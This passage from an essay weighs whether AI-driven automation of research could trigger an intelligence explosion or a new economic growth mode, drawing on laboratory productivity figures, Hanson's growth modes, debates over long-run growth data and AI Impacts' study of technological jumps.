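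Demand for computing has stayed close to the knife-edge for decades, which is a fair reason to expect it to stay there if computers keep doing the same kinds of work. But the elasticity depends on what people can buy. A company that needs no more spreadsheets might still want a million more engineers if each cost a few dollars a day. An AI that could do research would be a new product, so past demand for calculation is weak evidence of how much of it people would want.

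### Tools that already improve tools

Another counter-argument accepts that AI may speed up invention but denies that this is new. The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to further discoveries. Yet scientific progress has been roughly steady, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. He attributed this to obstacles that grow as a field advances. For example, each new result is harder to find, and researchers in a larger field need more time to keep up with one another.

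The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which *The New Yorker* published in 2021. One of his examples is the compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions that a machine can run. If a programmer writes a better compiler and has it process its own code, the result is a faster compiler. Repeating this gains nothing, because the new version follows the same rules as the old one, and someone has to think of better rules. Chiang believes that whole civilisations do improve themselves. For example, people invented better ways to write numbers, which helped many others calculate and invent things in turn.

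Chollet and Chiang are right that a feedback loop need not lead to an explosion. In the model's terms, Chollet's account of science implies a high β, which agrees with the value of 3 that Jones and Tonetti use. His evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The history of science is a weaker guide to automated research than to human research. Better tools have so far advanced research only through the people who used them, and tools could not produce more researchers at will. A telescope helps an astronomer but doesn't create another one, and training an astronomer takes more than twenty years. If AI could do the astronomer's work, a better AI would increase research effort directly, and laboratories could run more copies as fast as they could obtain chips. The history of science shows how much harder ideas become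 to find when research effort grows slowly, but not what happens when effort grows as quickly as the technology does.

For a long period, better tools did lead to more minds. Better farming fed more people, some of whom invented still better tools, which helps to explain the nearly hyperbolic growth of world population before 1970. That growth then slowed, partly because people who had become richer chose to have fewer children. The acceleration ended when technology stopped adding to the number of people. Whether that link could return in another form depends on whether AI systems can do a researcher's job, which Chiang's compiler plainly can't.

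### What the laboratories' figures show

Most of the evidence on this question comes from companies with an interest in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures about their own researchers and models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and where Cunningham works, has surveyed technical workers elsewhere. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test. The table compares their results.

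| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much more productive researchers feel with Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic, from a survey of its staff |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8 times | Anthropic |
| Research decisions where the model did better than people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
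| Share of research computing spent on AI coding | Up 100 times in six months | OpenAI |
| How much more productive technical workers feel with AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from a survey |
| Open-ended research projects that satisfied the original authors | 0 of 2 | Kirgis and colleagues |

Every row except the last comes from a company or a worker's own estimate. Workers' estimates can be badly wrong. In 2025, METR found that AI had slowed down a group of experienced programmers who thought it had sped them up. More code doesn't mean more progress either, since AI can write long programs as easily as short ones.

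Machines can take on a much larger share of research while speeding it up only modestly. Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads is 26 per cent, but even if that work took no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. As with faster coding in a software project, the rest of the work still takes time. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

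Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself, measuring AI's abilities with an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many tests. By their estimate, the loop becomes self-sustaining once each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, Anthropic would have needed to get at least 15 per cent more research done after switching to the newer model.

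The real gain appears to be smaller than 15 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's researchers have become four times as productive since then, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of METR's survey, would mean about 4 per cent a point.

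This is the best available estimate, but it could easily be wrong. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A more recent estimate, which covers the whole training process, is that they cut it to a tenth. If nothing else changes, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain from each point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

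They also identify bottlenecks inside AI research. If training requires two processes and AI can make only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for almost all the cost. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Either limit could produce what they call a growth spurt, a burst of rapid progress that fades. Researchers also need chips. In 2024, about 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. More AI researchers without more chips might wait longer for their results.

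An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and those skills are useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up its own improvement on such tasks than to speed up economic growth. An intelligence explosion inside the laboratory would then be hard to detect in the national accounts, at least until the AI systems learned to do messier work.

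The test by Kirgis and colleagues involved messier work. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked them to carry out the projects. The agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second model did no better on the one paper where the team tried it. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on two such case studies, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two projects are a very small sample, but the failure fits what Jones says about matrices, because the machines could do the calculations but still fell short on the research.

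The table's row on research decisions points the other way. Anthropic's newest model did better than the company's own researchers in nearly two cases out of three, and making such decisions well takes some of the judgement that Jones reserves for people. The two results don't contradict each other, because choosing the next step in a project that other people have set up is easier than running a whole project. But if independent tests confirm Anthropic's figure, machines will already have begun to take over one of the main human tasks left in AI research.

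## Which past transformations are the right comparison

The laboratories' figures can't yet show whether AI will take over research, so both sides also argue from history. Their conclusions depend on which past events they count as similar. An insurer estimating a forty-year-old mountaineer's risk of dying would get a low figure from the records of forty-year-olds and a much higher one from the records of mountaineers. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. People who say the singularity is nothing new use general-purpose technologies as their reference class, but there are at least two others to choose from.

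| Reference class | Known cases | What would happen if AI followed them |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many, including steam, electricity and computers | Growth would rise by up to about two percentage points in the best decades, and the long-run trend would stay much the same |
| Changes of growth mode | Two, or perhaps up to five | The world economy would double in months or weeks |
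| The appearance of humans among other animals | One | People would depend on the choices of a more capable kind of mind |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks most inventions, even fire, writing and computers, fit inside an era without changing its rate of growth, while a very few begin a new era. The first kind has by far the most evidence behind it. Hanson reports that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology affected the figures much. But he doesn't conclude from this that AI won't affect them.

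### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) tried to describe all of human history with a few constant growth rates. He started from DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest ones with newer figures, partly from genetics. People lived close to subsistence for most of the past, so population size is a fair guide to output. The resulting series has 54 data points over two million years, and three growth modes fitted it well. The table uses the rounded figures from his later article.

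| Growth mode | Time to double | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 |

Each change was also quick by the standards of the era it ended. Farming took over within a few thousand years, whereas the foraging population had taken a quarter of a million years to double. Industry took over within a few centuries.

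If another change of the same proportion followed, Hanson writes, the world economy would soon double in somewhere between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of three weeks to three months. His shorter range depends on his estimate in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the change to industry was still under way and the doubling time was slowly falling towards six years. So far the doubling time has risen instead. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists successive doublings of world output. The one that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. The longer range is therefore the safer reading of Hanson's pattern, but even an economy that doubled every three months would grow sixteenfold in a year.

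Very few cases support these numbers. Hanson's preferred model gives three possible doubling times for the next mode, of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. They are close together, but each repeats the proportions of just one earlier jump. The earliest of those jumps compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population, which Hanson acknowledges are different things. His dates are even less reliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, J. Storrs Hall finds it "a bit hard to swallow" that the next jump would be as large as earlier ones. Hanson was also cautious, writing in the abstract of the paper's December 2000 version only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the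 next century.

Even a weak pattern of this kind makes past transformations a reason to take the singularity seriously, as Karnofsky's argument from two past transitions did. Hanson, like Shalizi, calls the Industrial Revolution "an event worthy of the name 'singularity'". If it was one, then singularities happen, and anyone who cites it to make the idea sound familiar is also citing a precedent for growth speeding up about sixtyfold.

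A forecaster in 1700 could have argued that the next great invention probably wouldn't change the pace of growth much, because the watermill, the sailing ship and the printing press had all spread widely without doing so. That forecast, which rests on the same reasoning as the dismissal of the singularity, would have failed within two centuries. The same reasoning would have given correct forecasts in nearly every earlier century since farming began. A method with that record can still fail when it matters most, but the failure of the 1700 forecast doesn't show that the method is about to fail again.

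### Humans among other animals

Hanson's sequence can begin before humans existed. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years for some 550 million years, until an animal with hands and a human-sized brain began to spread. Vinge considered that event perhaps the closest parallel to the singularity.

This comparison suggests a very deep change, because the future of gorillas now depends more on what people decide than on anything gorillas do. The comparison is much less informative about speed. Early humans remained fairly scarce animals with stone tools for well over a million years. On the estimates that Hanson uses, their population grew from about 10,000 two million years ago to only about half a million over that time.

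The comparison with gorillas rests on only one case, and it differs from AI in an important way because gorillas did not design people, train them or decide when to release them. People can do all three with AI, so they may be able to avoid the gorillas' position. The case shows that a difference in intelligence can matter more than any tool, but not how likely AI is to create such a difference.

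### Whether growth was speeding up all along

Hanson's steps are only one way to read the long record. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that population growth had been accelerating for most of history. More people have more ideas, better ideas feed more people, and so the growth rate rises with the population. David Roodman, who studied the question for Open Philanthropy, applied a similar idea to world output. He sets out the difference between the two in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a critique of this work by the researcher Ben Garfinkel:

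growth rate = *s* × *y*^B

Here *y* is the size of the population or of the economy, and *s* is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. Kremer found that B was about 1, so doubling the population doubled its growth rate. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46 per cent. For any B above 0, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so Roodman thinks critics who argue over whether B is exactly 1 are asking the wrong question.

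Christiano's list of doublings seems to fit this view. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution was part of a curve that had been steepening for millennia, rather than a break from it.

Garfinkel found very little evidence for such a curve. Growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend thousands of years old. His main complaint is that most of the data are "extremely unreliable". Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to a single source. Even in the 1970s, Garfinkel says, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent, so a figure for the Bronze Age can be little more than a guess. When he fitted Roodman's kind of formula to population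 before 1700, B could have been anything from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. He put little weight on this result, because it used the same poor data.

Christiano answered that growth must have sped up long before there were factories. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, and had grown at that pace since 10,000 BC, it would already have grown about 13,000-fold by the year 0, far more than anyone believes. But he admitted that this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0, which is very uncertain. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about hundredfold growth before the year 0, which is much easier to believe.

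Roodman also accepts that growth may speed up in episodes. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. But he doesn't think this makes a singularity less likely. If Hanson's jumps continued, the growth mode after the next one could arrive within days, with the economy doubling in seconds. Karnofsky makes a milder version of this point in *A note on historical economic growth*, that a history of growth modes would be a reason to ask whether a still faster one is possible.

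Garfinkel's criticism is strong enough that we can't use the long record of growth to predict a date, or even to be confident that growth will speed up again. But it supports the argument that the singularity is nothing new less than it might seem to, because on his reading the pace of growth still changed greatly at least once, and no one can say with much confidence why. Christiano's conclusion from history is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large step away from the usual assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

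### Why the acceleration stopped around 1960

The dismissal has better support from the period since about 1960, when the world economy's growth rate stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, which would imply enormous increases in growth this century if extended.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who defends the *AI 2027* forecast, argues that the approaching singularity was in effect cancelled when the link between technology and population broke. Once richer people chose smaller families, new wealth went into more machines instead of more minds, and machines such as tractors can replace many farmhands but can't invent better tractors. He adds that AI could revive the singularity by letting people turn money into researchers again.

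One reader objected to the chart behind this account, which plots the economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. Counting back from 2020 spreads out the most recent decades and makes the slowdown look dramatic. If the chart counted back from 2100, the last few points would sit close together and nearly fit a straight line. Kurzweil's countdown chart has a similar fault. But Christiano also drew a version that plots doubling time against the size of the economy, without dates, and it still shows the slowdown.

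Growth has not sped up for about sixty years, which is a serious reason to doubt that it speeds up by itself. Sixty years is short compared with a trend of 10,000 years, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. But the economy has roughly doubled three times since 1960, and three doublings took about 2,700 years in the farming era, so the pause has been long when measured by how much has been produced and invented.

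How strongly the pause counts against AI depends on its cause. If ideas became harder to find, faster growth may be out of reach with or without AI. If Alexander is right that the number of minds stopped growing fast enough, the last sixty years are a poor guide to a world with machines that can do research, because they had none. Both causes probably played a part. Alexander himself mentions that the easiest discoveries had already been made. He also mentions that a growing share of people were becoming researchers, which should have made up for some of the missing population.

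### How often technology jumps

The claim that technology never moves in jumps is easier to test, because you can check individual technologies instead of the whole economy. The research group AI Impacts did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020. It began with about ninety suggestions of sudden progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a cash reward for good examples, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. It then looked for measures with usable historical data and ended up with 38 trends.

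AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. AI Impacts called a jump large if it amounted to at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

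Ten events in history passed both tests. The table includes five of them, followed by three famous cases that did not.

| Case | What AI Impacts measured | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 years |
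| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which any material superconducts | 140 years |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Penicillin | American deaths from syphilis | Less than 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | Less than 10 years |

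Technology does sometimes jump. Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers went looking for jumps, so that share is too high for technology in general, and they describe it as something like an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about four of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and suspected that even four was too many. Jumps are also rare in any given period. On average, AI Impacts' trends each had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which gives a trend roughly a one in twenty chance of having one in the next fifty years.

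A technology can make a huge jump on some measure without changing the world. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Penicillin, by contrast, made syphilis treatment far easier to bear, even though it didn't cause a sudden drop in deaths from the disease. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that made a huge jump and also changed history, though even they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

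Several of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic travel until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then planes were several times faster than ships, so the record for the fastest crossing jumped in a single day. AI could produce a similar surprise if its reliability improved slowly until companies no longer had to check its work. But the investigation included two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of even ten years' progress in either.

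The study shows that sudden progress sometimes happens, but it gives a reason to expect gradual progress in most cases. It provides little evidence about a new growth mode, since none of the ten jumps visibly changed the growth of the world economy.

### Whether AI belongs in the rare class

Someone who thinks the singularity is nothing new can accept all this history and still object that people use it in a circular way. On this view, those who compare AI with farming or the first humans have usually already decided that AI is special. They choose other special events for comparison, then conclude from those events that AI will be special.

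Hanson gives the best argument for this objection, though he expects another jump. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he counts at most five changes of growth mode in all of history, including the time before humans. Yet progress can feed on itself in countless ways. Denser cities, for example, produce more inventions, some of which make taller and denser cities possible. Almost none of these loops ever transformed the economy, so he thinks that being able to imagine an intelligence explosion is nowhere near enough to make it likely. His own reason for expecting human-level AI to start a new growth mode is that factories could then produce workers as quickly as they now produce machines.

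Another problem with the class of growth modes is that it contains only successes, since farming and industry belong to it because growth sped up after them. The class can suggest how large the change would be if AI started a new mode, but to estimate how likely that is, one would also need to count all the promising inventions that did not start one.

The same objection applies to the dismissal. Classing AI with electricity assumes that it is a tool people will use to invent things, when the dispute is about whether AI will do the inventing. The classes also overlap. Steam was a general-purpose technology that added very little to growth for decades, but it was also part of the change to industry. Someone in 1800 who correctly classed it with the watermill could not have used that to predict industrialization.

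A fairer method is to start with the common class and then adjust for evidence about the particular case, as AI Impacts recommends doing with its own figures. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty technologies as broad as electricity starts a new growth mode, and that the ability to do research without people is ten times as common among those that start one as among those that don't. A technology known to have that ability would then have odds of 10 to 19 of starting a new growth mode, or a chance of about 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent based on the class alone.

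Both numbers are invented, and we can't get good ones from history because no past technology had the ability in question. But the example shows that one side skips the low starting point by assuming that AI is like farming, while the other looks only at the record of electricity and ignores evidence that could raise the estimate. That evidence has to come from AI itself, and the early results on automated research are mixed.
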